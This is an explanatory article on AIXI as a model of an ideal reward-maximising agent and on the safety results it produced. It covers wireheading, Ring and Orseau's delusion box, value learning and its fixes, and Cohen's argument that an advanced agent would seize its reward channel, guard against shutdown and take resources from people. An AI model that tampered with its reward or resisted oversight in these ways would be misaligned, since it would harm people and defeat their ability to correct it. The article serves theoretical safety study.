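# AIXI as a blueprint for aligned AI, and the safety results that outlasted it

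## What AIXI is and why safety researchers used it

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent. It starts out knowing nothing about the world except that it follows some rule a computer could carry out, and it takes the actions it expects to bring the most reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. He combined sequential decision theory, which assumes the agent already knows how likely each outcome is, with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, which supplies those probabilities when the agent doesn't know them. No computer, however large, could run AIXI. It is useful to AI safety researchers because one formula determines everything the agent does, so they can prove what such an agent would do about its reward signal, its own shutdown or its own ignorance before anyone can build one.

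### The cycle of action and percept

The agent and its environment take turns. At step *t* the agent outputs an action *a*ₜ, and the environment returns a percept *e*ₜ, made up of an observation *o*ₜ and a numerical reward *r*ₜ. The history is all the actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history, and an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis supervised by Hutter, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor commands and data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a set goal.

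The agent's task is to maximize its total reward. Because an endless sum may be infinite, the total either ends at a final step *m*, called the horizon, or gives later rewards less weight so that it stays finite. A policy's value is its expected total reward. Most work on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant about the past, and often that the agent can recover from any mistake. AIXI's theory makes neither assumption, so the next percept may depend on the whole history, and some mistakes may be permanent.

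AIXI receives reward on the same input channel as everything else it perceives. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) explains this choice by saying that humans will in the end be the environment the agent communicates with, and that they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. But in AIXI's formal definition, reward is just a number that comes in with each percept, whether or not a human produced it.

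If the agent knew the true environment, written μ, it would only have to plan, which it could do with unlimited computing power by checking every possible course of action. Deciding what to do when μ is unknown is harder, and AIXI uses Solomonoff's work for this.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

Take a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits from fair coin flips as its program. The universal prior ξ gives each string *x* the probability that the machine's output begins with *x*:

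$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here *U* is the machine, *p* runs over the programs whose output starts with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of *p* in bits. A particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 1/1024, and an 11-bit program with half that. Short programs therefore get the most weight, though long programs that fit the data still get some. This is a precise form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. The length of the shortest program that produces *x* is its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*(*x*), so ξ(*x*) is at least 2 to the power −*K*(*x*).

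Two technicalities matter later. First, some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols may sum to less than one, which makes ξ a semimeasure rather than a probability distribution. Second, program lengths depend on the reference machine *U* used to measure simplicity. Changing *U* adds at most a constant to every length, which is harmless for prediction in the long run but much less so for an agent that acts.

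The case for using ξ rests on a theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. Suppose some computable process μ generates a sequence of zeros and ones, and a forecaster who has never heard of μ predicts each symbol with ξ. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the bound on the forecaster's total expected squared error:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}_\mu\Big[\big(\xi(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)+O(1)$$

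The left side adds up the errors over the whole infinite sequence, and the right side is a fixed number, so the errors must shrink towards zero. If the shortest program for μ is 1,000 bits long, the total squared error is at most about 347, apart from a constant. The forecaster needs to assume only that μ is computable.

### How AIXI chooses an action

Hutter's step was to let the programs read actions. Each program now takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts, so each program is a candidate environment. In step *t*, AIXI takes the action

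$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The expression is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that, given the actions taken so far and some imagined future actions, output the percepts received so far followed by a particular sequence of imagined future percepts. The bracket is the total reward in that imagined future. The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from the horizon. At each future step, the agent averages over the percepts it might receive and assumes it will choose the best action after seeing which one arrives. The outermost arg max picks the action with the highest total. The agent repeats the calculation after the next percept.

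AIXI learns and explores without a separate part of the formula for either. It learns because programs that contradict the history drop out of the last sum. It tries something new when what it might find out is worth enough future reward to justify the risk.

A toy case shows both, with an agent that has two buttons and three candidate environments. The left button gives a reward of 0.5 every time in all three. The right button always gives 0 in environment A, always gives 1 in B, and gives 1 or 0 with equal chance in C. Suppose the shortest program for A is 2 bits long and those for B and C are 3 bits each. (Real programs would be far longer, but only the differences in length affect the result.) The weights are then 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, or 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 after scaling them to sum to one.

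| Environment | Right button pays | Prior weight | Weight after right pays 1 | Weight after right pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 4/5 |
| B | 1 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0 |
| C | 1 or 0, equal chance | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

The last two columns follow from Bayes' rule, in the form used in *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis on a software demonstration of these agents. The rule multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to the percept, then divides by the probability the whole mixture gave to it. Before any press, the mixture gives the right button a 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 chance of paying. If it pays, B's weight rises from 1/4 to (1/4 × 1) ÷ (3/8) = 2/3. A's weight falls to zero, and no later percept can raise it.

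With one press remaining, the agent presses left, because it expects 0.5 from the left button and 3/8 from the right. With three presses remaining, it starts on the right, because that gives an expected total of 1.625, compared with at most 1.5 for starting on the left. The first press on the right brings 3/8 on average. If it gives a reward (chance 3/8), the two remaining presses on the right are worth 5/6 each on average, which adds 3/8 × 2 × 5/6 = 5/8. If it does not (chance 5/8), the agent switches to the left and collects 1 from the two remaining presses, which adds another 5/8. After a reward on the first press, the agent expects 5/6 from the right and 0.5 from the left, so it presses right again.

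### What AIXI's guarantees amount to

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, *From AGI to ASI*, Google DeepMind, June 2026). This is true more or less by construction, since the formula maximises that average. AIXI does not necessarily do best in any particular environment, and a more specialised algorithm may well beat it on a fixed set of tasks.

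Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, turned the same average into a definition of intelligence in 2007. In the informal version that Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, quote, intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formal version scores a policy π by its value *V* in every computable environment ν and gives simple environments more weight:

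$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V_\nu^{\pi}$$

AIXI has the highest possible score, again by definition.

The more substantial guarantee concerns prediction. Leike proves that if the true environment is among the candidates, the value the agent expects from following any policy converges to that policy's true value. This condition is called realizability. For AIXI, it means that the real environment must be computable, which Leike defends as a weak assumption because nothing known in physics contradicts it.

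But the theorem covers only the actions the agent actually takes. In the two-button example, an agent that looks just one press ahead goes left every time. Its forecasts for the left button are perfect, but if it lives in environment B, it never finds out that the other button gives twice the reward. A longer horizon fixed the problem in that example, but it doesn't in general. Aslanides cites a theorem by Laurent Orseau and Leike that AIXI can fail to become optimal even in the limit. In some computable environment, after some point its value stays half a unit below the best achievable, on a scale from 0 to 1. This happens because the agent eventually judges that its current policy is good enough and that exploring further would lose more reward than it gained.

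In his 2007 exposition, Hutter wrote "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", but he labeled this a claim rather than a theorem. He also conceded that error bounds as strong as Solomonoff's cannot hold for an agent that acts.

Neither Kolmogorov complexity nor AIXI is computable. Hutter described AIXI as computable only asymptotically. Leike showed that there is not even a procedure whose successive guesses at AIXI's action are sure to settle on the right one, although such procedures exist for policies whose value is within any chosen margin of AIXI's. Hutter also constructed a bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps. Its computing time grows as *t* · 2ˡ, and when *l* is only 100, 2ˡ is already about 10³⁰.

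*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2011) introduced the first approximation of AIXI that a real computer could run. It replaced the sum over all programs with a mixture of predictors that look back only a limited number of steps, and the exhaustive look-ahead with a random sample of possible futures. The method is now of historical interest. The systems that have since come to dominate AI grew out of neural networks and owe little to AIXI.

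### A blueprint or an analytical tool

Researchers have used the theory in two ways, and mixing them up causes much confusion. The first treats AIXI as a blueprint. Hutter presented it as a definition of the problem that AI research is trying to solve, with approximation and training still to be done. He also wrote that AI systems should have the goal of being useful to humans. On this view, engineers approximate the formula as closely as they can and make the system safe by giving it the right goal, for instance through the right rewards.

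The other use of AIXI is to study what very strong optimisation leads to, whether or not anyone ever builds such an agent. Yudkowsky (2015) calls it "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory", after the idealised bodies of physics textbooks. The sphere is unrealistic, but a student who cannot picture it will not understand more complicated cases either. An Alignment Forum article, *Unbounded analysis*, makes the same argument using chess. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could ever play the game. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how to play it perfectly with unlimited computing power, by searching every line of play to the end. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before a computer beat the world champion, but Shannon's method showed that he understood what the task involved, as Poe had not. The article also calls AIXI a watershed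 for alignment theory, partly because it gave researchers a fully specified example of an agent with the wrong goals.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, make the fullest case for using AIXI as an analytical tool. They argue that testing and formal verification apply only to systems that already exist, but that researchers can study later systems as the pioneers of astronautics studied spacecraft before Sputnik, by working out from physical law what they could do. The engineer Eric Drexler named this kind of work exploratory engineering. Their closest parallel comes from computer security, where Butler Lampson used theoretical models in 1973 to identify the confinement problem, which is roughly how to stop a program from leaking the data it handles. Muehlhauser and Hibbard grant that the Monte Carlo version of AIXI plays Pac-Man and other simple games, and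 that some experts see no route from there to human-level AI. This matters little for their purpose, because AIXI was the first model of intelligent behaviour across many domains that was specified completely enough for formal arguments.

Later discussions often omit their caveat that AIXI itself is uncomputable and therefore falls outside exploratory engineering by their own standard, since the field deals with things that physical law permits. They mean finitely computable variants of AIXI, and they maintain that the safety results they describe do not depend on infinite computation.

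The comparison with rockets is weak in one respect. Newton's laws were going to hold for any rocket, but no comparable law makes future AI systems maximise a reward or reason from a universal prior. Muehlhauser and Hibbard can say that a result holds for every agent with a certain mathematical structure, but the mathematics doesn't show whether a real system has that structure.

Because of a similar worry, the essay *Modeling versus Implementation*, written by someone who uses AIXI for modelling, limits what abstract models should be used for. It largely accepts using them to predict why an alignment plan will fail, but sets a much higher bar for concluding that a plan will succeed, since the model must then stay accurate through vast increases in intelligence. This favours AIXI, which already describes an agent at the limit of intelligence. A reply to the essay prefers proofs about algorithms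 close to the ones that will actually run, and accepts models like AIXI mainly as a fallback and as a way to demonstrate threats. It also warns modellers not to assume away the core of the problem.

Most of the safety literature on AIXI uses it as a tool for analysis. Everitt and colleagues list extensions of the framework for studying self-modification, knowledge-seeking, death and suicide, agents that tamper with their own observations, and agents that are part of their world. In each extension, researchers change one part of the definition and work out what the ideal agent would do.

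Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg and so are hardly neutral, still call AIXI the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. But they write that modern AI is arguably not driven mainly by this theory, and that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which sets limits for every engine but does not explain how to build a modern one. They also point out that because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training procedure together. A trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data.

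### The four assumptions

Every result proved about AIXI depends on at least one of four assumptions. How many of them a safety result depends on largely determines how far it applies to other systems.

1. Explicit maximisation of a reward percept. At every step the agent plans so as to make a number on its input channel as large as possible. Standard reinforcement learning is different, as *Modeling versus Implementation* notes: it trains a system on a reward signal, and the system later carries out the behaviours it has learned.

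2. A universal Bayesian prior. The agent gives every computable environment some weight, simpler ones more, and updates by Bayes' rule. Odd hypotheses keep their weight until the evidence counts against them, and the true environment is in the set from the start.

3. An agent outside its environment. In Hutter's model the agent and the environment are two machines with private memories, joined only by the channels for actions and percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic model. It is accurate for a program that plays chess or video games and often false for agents in the real world, which run on hardware that the world can damage or alter.

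4. Unlimited computation. The agent works out every consequence of every hypothesis instantly and at no cost, while its environment has to be computable. AIXI is therefore uncertain about which world it is in, but never about what follows from its own beliefs, and it never meets an equal.

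## Why a reward maximiser would take control of its reward signal

AIXI acts to make the number on its reward channel as large as possible, and the easiest way to do that may be to take over the channel. Researchers use the term wireheading for gaining reward by controlling the reward signal instead of doing the intended task. Hibbard (2012) explains in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the name comes from rats that neglected eating to activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains.

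In his early writing on AIXI, Hutter thought it would probably not take control of its reward signal. He accepted that any sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the humans who reward it, but he expected AIXI to leave the reward hardware alone, for the same reason that most people avoid hard drugs. He gave the same answer in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012): "Likely no, since long-term reward would be small (death)". By then, though, he was pointing readers to a 2011 paper that had reached the opposite conclusion.

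The comparison with drugs depends on drugs damaging the people who take them. An agent that could set its reward to the maximum without damaging itself would not have that reason not to do it.

### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out what AIXI-like agents would do if they could rewrite their own inputs. They divided the environment into an inner environment, where the intended task is, and a "delusion box" between the inner environment and the agent's sensors. Each step then goes as follows:

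1. The agent outputs an action with two parts, a program *d* for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment.
2. The inner environment responds to the ordinary action with an observation *o*ᵉ. It has no access to the program.
3. The box runs the program on this observation, and the agent receives the result, *o* = *d*(*o*ᵉ).

At first, the program passes every observation on unchanged. The agent does not know that its actions have two parts, so it has to discover the box by exploring. The box stands for anything the agent could do that would have the same effect, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

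Reward is part of the observation, so an agent that seeks reward does best by programming the box to replace the reward with 1, the highest possible value. The agent can leave the rest of the observation unchanged and still receive accurate information about the world.

How soon it does this depends on how confident it is that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box, and *r* the average reward it would get without using the box. If it uses the box, it expects at least *P* × 1 per step, even if it would get nothing at all should the box turn out not to exist. If it doesn't use the box, it expects at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*) × 1, which generously supposes that it would earn perfect reward in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore certain to be better once

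$$P \;>\; P\,r+(1-P),\qquad\text{that is, once}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

| Average reward without the box, *r* | Probability above which the agent uses the box, 1/(2 − *r*) | The same, if ordinary work also averages *r* where there is no box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

An agent that already earns a high reward from ordinary work needs more confidence before it switches, but the threshold stays below 1 unless its reward is already perfect. The middle column gives an upper limit on this threshold. Ring and Orseau write that the agent uses the box "no later than" this point, and it may well do so earlier. If ordinary work yields a reward of *r* whether or not there is a box, the agent compares *P* with *r*, which gives the lower thresholds in the last column.

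Ring and Orseau assume, but do not show, that the agent has explored enough for its estimate *P* to be as high as the argument needs. The assumption can fail, because AIXI can stop exploring while it is still wrong about actions it hasn't tried.

Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward doesn't help if it judges success by what it observes. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached the goal, and each step of delay halves the value of getting there. Suppose really reaching the goal takes 10 steps, but the box could produce convincing observations in 3. Really reaching the goal is worth 2⁻¹⁰ and using the box is worth at least *P* × 2⁻³, so the agent uses the box once *P* exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.

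Their prediction-seeking agent, which gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next input, also uses the box. It makes many errors while learning to predict a complicated world, but soon makes none if the box gives it a constant sequence. Once the agent thinks the box probably exists, it switches to that sequence. Unlike the reward-seeker, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see what is happening in the world. Only an agent whose utility is knowledge of its environment has a lasting reason to leave the box alone.

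Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" backed by "arguments", and prove them fully only where they can. The argument about the reward-seeker is the firmest because it is a short calculation once *P* is high enough. The argument about the prediction-seeker relies on an approximate count of future errors.

At this stage, Ring and Orseau's agents also cannot die, so they have nothing to lose by using the box, and Hutter's reason for expecting AIXI to refrain does not apply. Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's program, and argue that the reward-seeker still uses the box and otherwise acts to keep itself intact. Hutter seems to have changed his view. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2020 paper he co-wrote, says that AIXI cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks because of its "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking", and cites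 Ring and Orseau.

AIXIjs, Aslanides's software demonstration of AIXI and its variants, includes a small version of the same choice. The agent moves around a grid of tiles. In the standard set-up, each move reduces its reward by 1, and one tile has a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 per step. The wireheading demonstration adds a tile that alters the agent's sensors so that they report maximum reward from then on, whatever happens on the grid. An agent that knows about this tile goes there instead of to the dispenser. The demonstration supports only the part of the argument about planning. AIXIjs agents choose among typically 5 to 100 candidate environments written by a programmer, so the demonstration cannot show whether an agent would discover such a shortcut for itself.

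### Utility over a model of the world

According to Hibbard, the problem arose because all three agents computed their utility from observations, which they could change without changing anything else. He proposed that an agent should instead infer a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then compute utility from that model. He compared this to thinking about his dogs when they were out of sight. He believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, and because he cared about the dogs themselves, he wanted his beliefs about them to be accurate.

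In the formal version, the agent picks the single most probable model *q* given its history *h*. Since it can't be sure what state the modelled world is in, it averages over the possible histories *z* of the model's internal states:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

One of his two worked examples has a switch the agent can observe directly. The switch takes a random position every four steps and holds it in between. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its previous action matched the switch's current position. It can also overwrite its own view of the switch, which gives it a simple delusion box. If it keeps watching, it can predict three steps out of four and has to guess the fourth, so it averages 3/4 + 1/8 = 0.875. If it keeps overwriting its view, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. The agent therefore leaves its observations alone, because it needs accurate information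 to do well.

An agent can lose this reason to keep observing. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs observations to make predictions, so it stops placing extra value on them. He also acknowledges that he has two examples and no proof covering a broad class of agents. He does prove that an agent would not rewrite its utility function to make delusion attractive. The proof assumes that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement and that the environment can neither read nor change its program.

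A more serious difficulty is that the designer has to specify what the agent should value before the agent has a model of its environment. Hibbard suggests specifications such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which the agent would match to something in its model after learning one. But the specification may match nothing in the model, and Hibbard accepts that the method cannot work in arbitrary environments. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) adds that writing a utility function over an agent's internal states may be very hard if the designers can't interpret those states, as with a neural network.

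An agent whose utility function is defined over states of the world can still wirehead, because its sensors are part of that world. The function can give its highest value to a state in which the sensors report maximum reward. To avoid this, the function has to ignore the condition of the sensors, so someone must work out which parts of the agent's model of the world represent them.

### Learning what to value

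If writing down the right utility function is too hard, the agent could learn it. Daniel Dewey proposed this in 2011 in *Learning What to Value*. In the passage that LessWrong's *Value learning* quotes, he gives the agent "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each one given the agent's history of interactions. To choose an action, the agent looks at every possible future history and judges it by the utility functions that would be probable if that history came about, as *Value learners & wireheading* explains. For an action *a*, possible histories *h* and utility functions *U*, the value is

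$$V(a)=\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

The weakness is that the agent's actions affect the evidence that shapes *P*(*U* | *h*), its future beliefs about what is valuable. It can therefore gain by seeking evidence for a utility function that is easy to satisfy. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes when this happens for some types of agents and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

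Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a chess-playing agent that learns its goal from its rewards. It is considering two utility functions. Both assign 0 to a neutral position, but the first assigns −1 to a loss and the second assigns +1. The agent correctly thinks the first is more likely, with probability 2/3. It can reach the neutral position or lose, and it can also alter its reward sensor to always report +1.

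The agent values the neutral position at 0. If it loses with an accurate sensor, its expected utility is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. But if it rigs the sensor to report +1 and then loses, only the second utility function fits the observed reward, so the agent would become certain that losing is good. It therefore gives this plan a value of 1, so it rigs the sensor and loses on purpose.

### Value reinforcement learning

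Everitt and Hutter's repair still has the agent learn a utility function from rewards but limits which actions it may take. In their model, a human or a program judges the true state of the world and sends out a reward, which the agent's sensor may distort before the agent receives it. The agent has two sets of beliefs, *B* and *C*. *B* predicts what reward the agent will observe in each state, taking any tampering into account. *C* gives a probability to each candidate utility function, and so to each possible undistorted reward in a given state.

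The second set of beliefs makes no difference by itself. Once the agent has seen reward *r* in state *s*, it rules out every utility function that does not assign *r* to *s*, so its expected utility equals the reward it observes. Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further restriction, the agent gives every action the same value as an ordinary reward maximiser.

The restriction compares the two sets of beliefs. The agent may take an action only if, in every state *s* that it thinks the action could lead to,

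$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every reward } r$$

The rewards the agent expects to see in a state must match what it thinks the state is worth. The chess player thinks a loss is worth +1 with probability 1/3. If it rigged its sensor, it would expect to see +1 with certainty. These probabilities differ, so it isn't allowed to rig the sensor and lose. The designer doesn't have to list forbidden kinds of tampering or find the sensors in the agent's internal states.

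The theorem follows in a few lines. Bayes' rule gives the agent's belief in a utility function *u* after seeing reward *r* in state *s*, and averaging over the rewards it expects to see gives

$$C(u)\sum_r \frac{B(r\mid s)}{C(r\mid s)}\,C(r\mid s,u)=C(u)$$

because the fraction equals 1 for a permitted action and the remaining probabilities sum to 1. On average, then, no permitted action shifts the agent's beliefs about what is valuable. It can still learn from the particular reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to a fridge: deciding to look inside should not tell you whether there is milk, but looking should. The value of a permitted action becomes

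$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The observed reward is no longer part of what the agent maximises, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with it. The chess player now compares −1/3 for losing with 0 for the neutral position, so it doesn't lose on purpose.

If the agent instead maximised utility according to its current beliefs *C* at every step, each new piece of evidence would change its goal. Its existing goal would give it a reason to prevent that change. Everitt and Hutter expect such an agent to avoid learning and, in the extreme case, to remove its own ability to learn.

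They also tested the restriction on a toy problem with 20 states. Each state combined one of five conditions of the world with one of four sensor settings. The sensor either reported the reward accurately, reversed its sign, always gave −3 or always gave +3. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at +3. The restricted agent inferred the correct probabilities for the ten candidate utility functions from two states where the experimenters had guaranteed that the sensor was accurate. With most parameter settings, the restriction allowed it to choose only states with accurate sensors.

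The experiment leaves out much of what makes the problem hard. The agent makes one choice and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave long sequences of actions to later work in both the experiment and the theorem. The theorem also requires *B* and *C* to agree whenever the sensors report accurately, and they have no general way to ensure this. If the pool contains a utility function that defines utility as whatever the sensor reports, that function will fit every reward the agent sees, whether or not the agent has tampered with the sensor. The agent could still deceive itself by accident, or someone else could tamper with it. Everitt and Hutter call the results a tentative starting point. Later work, including *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), looks for design principles that remove an agent's incentive to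 tamper with its reward process.

### Why a learner would test its reward channel

Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had already found the box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would come to consider tampering just by trying to work out where its reward comes from. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

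Suppose we had a magic box whose screen showed how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. We point a camera at the screen, and a computer reads the number and gives it to the agent as its reward. This setup assumes we can already measure what we care about. The agent still has to learn what determines its reward, and at least two hypotheses fit everything it has seen. The distal hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the screen, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees.

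The agent can test the distal and proximal hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis. No observation could refute the proximal one, because information about the screen reaches the agent only through the camera. An agent that maximises reward will then try to control the camera's input.

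Designers might try to rule this out in training by covering the camera and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". But the agent could keep a slightly longer version of the proximal hypothesis, in which reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. Cohen thinks similar measures might make the proximal hypothesis so complicated that the agent ignores it, and he would like someone to investigate whether this could work.

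The argument goes on to outcomes much worse than holding up a piece of paper. Cohen's interviewers suggest that an agent could more easily change a line of its own code than take over the world. He replies that if people noticed the change, they would shut the agent down, and it would lose all its later reward. To collect maximum reward for as long as possible, it would have to secure itself against people first. It would also gain from using more and more energy to raise the probability of keeping its reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. According to the University of Oxford's summary, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, such an agent would outcompete people for resources like energy, leaving none for things like growing food. Hutter had thought that concern for the long term would keep AIXI from tampering, but in the argument he later published with Cohen and Osborne, that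 concern gives an agent a reason to remove anyone who might interfere.

The argument rests on six assumptions. In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimates how likely each is to fail among very advanced agents whose developers are not trying to avoid the problem.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Cohen's odds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | It does well without asking where its reward comes from | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of agents |
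| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | The design makes it pessimistic about the unknown, or keeps it close to what a human would do | 40% that it fails for at least 40% |
| It has no large built-in bias against the proximal hypothesis | It has only ever dealt with a simple world, such as chess | 25% that it fails for at least 35% |
| Testing the hypotheses costs it little | It cares only about the near future | 30% that it fails for at least 30% |
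| With a rich enough choice of actions, it can probably do anything that theory does not rule out | Its operator stays physically sealed in with it until the task ends | 15% that it fails for at least 10% |
| It can beat a less capable opponent in any game that can be won | Its advantage over people never becomes large enough | 5% that it fails for at least 1% |

These are one person's judgements. Cohen deliberately made them optimistic to argue that the chance of catastrophe is more than 35% even if one concedes a lot to the other side.

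The assumption about bias against the proximal hypothesis depends most clearly on the agent's situation. For a program that has only ever played chess, "winning brings reward" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that describes the Earth, a computer on it and a memory cell that records wins. By AIXI's measure of simplicity, an extra 30 bits of description makes a hypothesis about a billion times less likely. Both hypotheses fit the past equally well, so this ratio stays the same until the agent runs an experiment that distinguishes them. Cohen agrees that an agent with odds like these and only a few rewards left to collect should not bother to test. But an agent that works in the real world already needs to understand computers and cameras, so the proximal hypothesis adds little to its model.

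The pessimistic and short-sighted designs are meant to break an assumption. Most developers want agents that plan far ahead and keep learning, so Cohen doubts that they would adopt these designs by accident.

The assumption about forming hypotheses has drawn a different objection. Cohen defends it with the example of an agent that gets 50 tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, the agent has to work out early what earns reward in each game and then pursue it. A reply in the Alignment Forum discussion of Cohen's essay grants that the agent could form the hypothesis but questions whether it would act on it. The reply gives the example of a monk who knows that narcotics would feel more intensely rewarding than meditation but refuses them because taking them would change his goals. The reply is right that seeing a way to get reward is different from wanting to use it.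 The objection doesn't apply to AIXI, which by definition picks whatever action brings the most expected reward, but whether trained networks pursue reward at all is a separate question.

Cohen also argues that the repairs in the 2019 work on reward tampering prevent an agent from tampering with its inputs only if the agent already has a correct model of its environment. Designers can supply one for chess but not for the real world. Hibbard similarly conceded that his method needs some prior knowledge of the environment. If designers can describe what they care about in terms that the agent's model is sure to contain, they can make the agent value it directly. Otherwise the agent has to learn its goal from signals, and it may learn to value the signals instead.

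### Which of AIXI's assumptions these results need

Of the four assumptions behind AIXI, unlimited computation matters least here. The delusion-box threshold is a simple comparison that an agent with limited computation could also make. An agent must be very capable to find a way to tamper with its reward signal and defend it against people, but Cohen and his co-authors assume these abilities separately and do not require infinite computing power.

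As Hibbard points out, Ring and Orseau's argument also works for any prior over environments, not just the universal one, provided the agent comes to think the box probable enough. The universal prior includes tampering among its hypotheses from the start if some computable environment allows it. A narrower prior could leave tampering out, or make it so unlikely that the agent never investigates it.

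The results only partly assume that the agent is outside its environment. They require the reward channel to be inside the environment, where the agent can reach it. But in the basic delusion-box argument, the agent's program is outside the environment, so tampering cannot damage the program. If tampering could damage it, the agent would have to weigh that danger, as Hutter first suggested, although it may respond by making itself safer instead of leaving its reward alone.

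Explicit maximisation of reward is the assumption that the results about reward-seekers require. A somewhat weaker version is enough for self-delusion, since the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also delude themselves, and they maximise other quantities that they compute from their observations. Hibbard's repair and Everitt and Hutter's both make the agent value states of the world instead of the signal it receives. This can remove AIXI's reason to tamper without changing its other three assumptions, as long as the new utility function does not itself value what the sensors report.

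## Agents that seek knowledge instead of reward

The repairs by Hibbard and by Everitt and Hutter both rely on a utility function that people must specify or the agent must learn. Laurent Orseau, who co-wrote the delusion-box paper, designed a knowledge-seeking agent that requires neither step. It plans the way AIXI does, but its utility is how much it finds out about its environment. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) describes it as completely autonomous because, unlike AIXI, it needs no teacher to reward it.

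### Why the delusion box teaches it nothing

In the version that Ring and Orseau analyse, every candidate environment is a deterministic program, so a single wrong prediction rules it out. Let ρ(*h*) be the total prior weight of the programs that still fit the history *h*. The agent's utility is

$$u(h)=-\rho(h)$$

so it rises whenever the agent discards a program. The agent looks only at the utility it will have a fixed number of steps from now, and the order in which it learns things before then makes no difference.

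Suppose a screen shows one of four fixed pictures, and there may or may not be a delusion box that lets the agent change what it sees. Suppose also that the eight possible environments are equally likely. The agent tries to use the box to blank the screen. If the screen goes blank, the box exists, and ρ(*h*) falls from 1 to 1/2. It stays at 1/2 while the agent keeps the screen blank, because the screen would be blank in all four remaining environments. If the agent turns the box off and looks at the picture, ρ(*h*) falls to 1/8. The agent therefore uses the box once, to find out whether it exists, and then looks at the picture.

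Ring and Orseau's general argument has the same form. While the box hides the world, ρ(*h*) cannot fall below the combined weight of all environments that contain a box. The true environment is only one of these, so the agent can always do better by looking at the world. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013) that an agent cannot fake knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put in front of its own sensors. He thought knowledge might be the only non-trivial utility with this property, but he wasn't sure.

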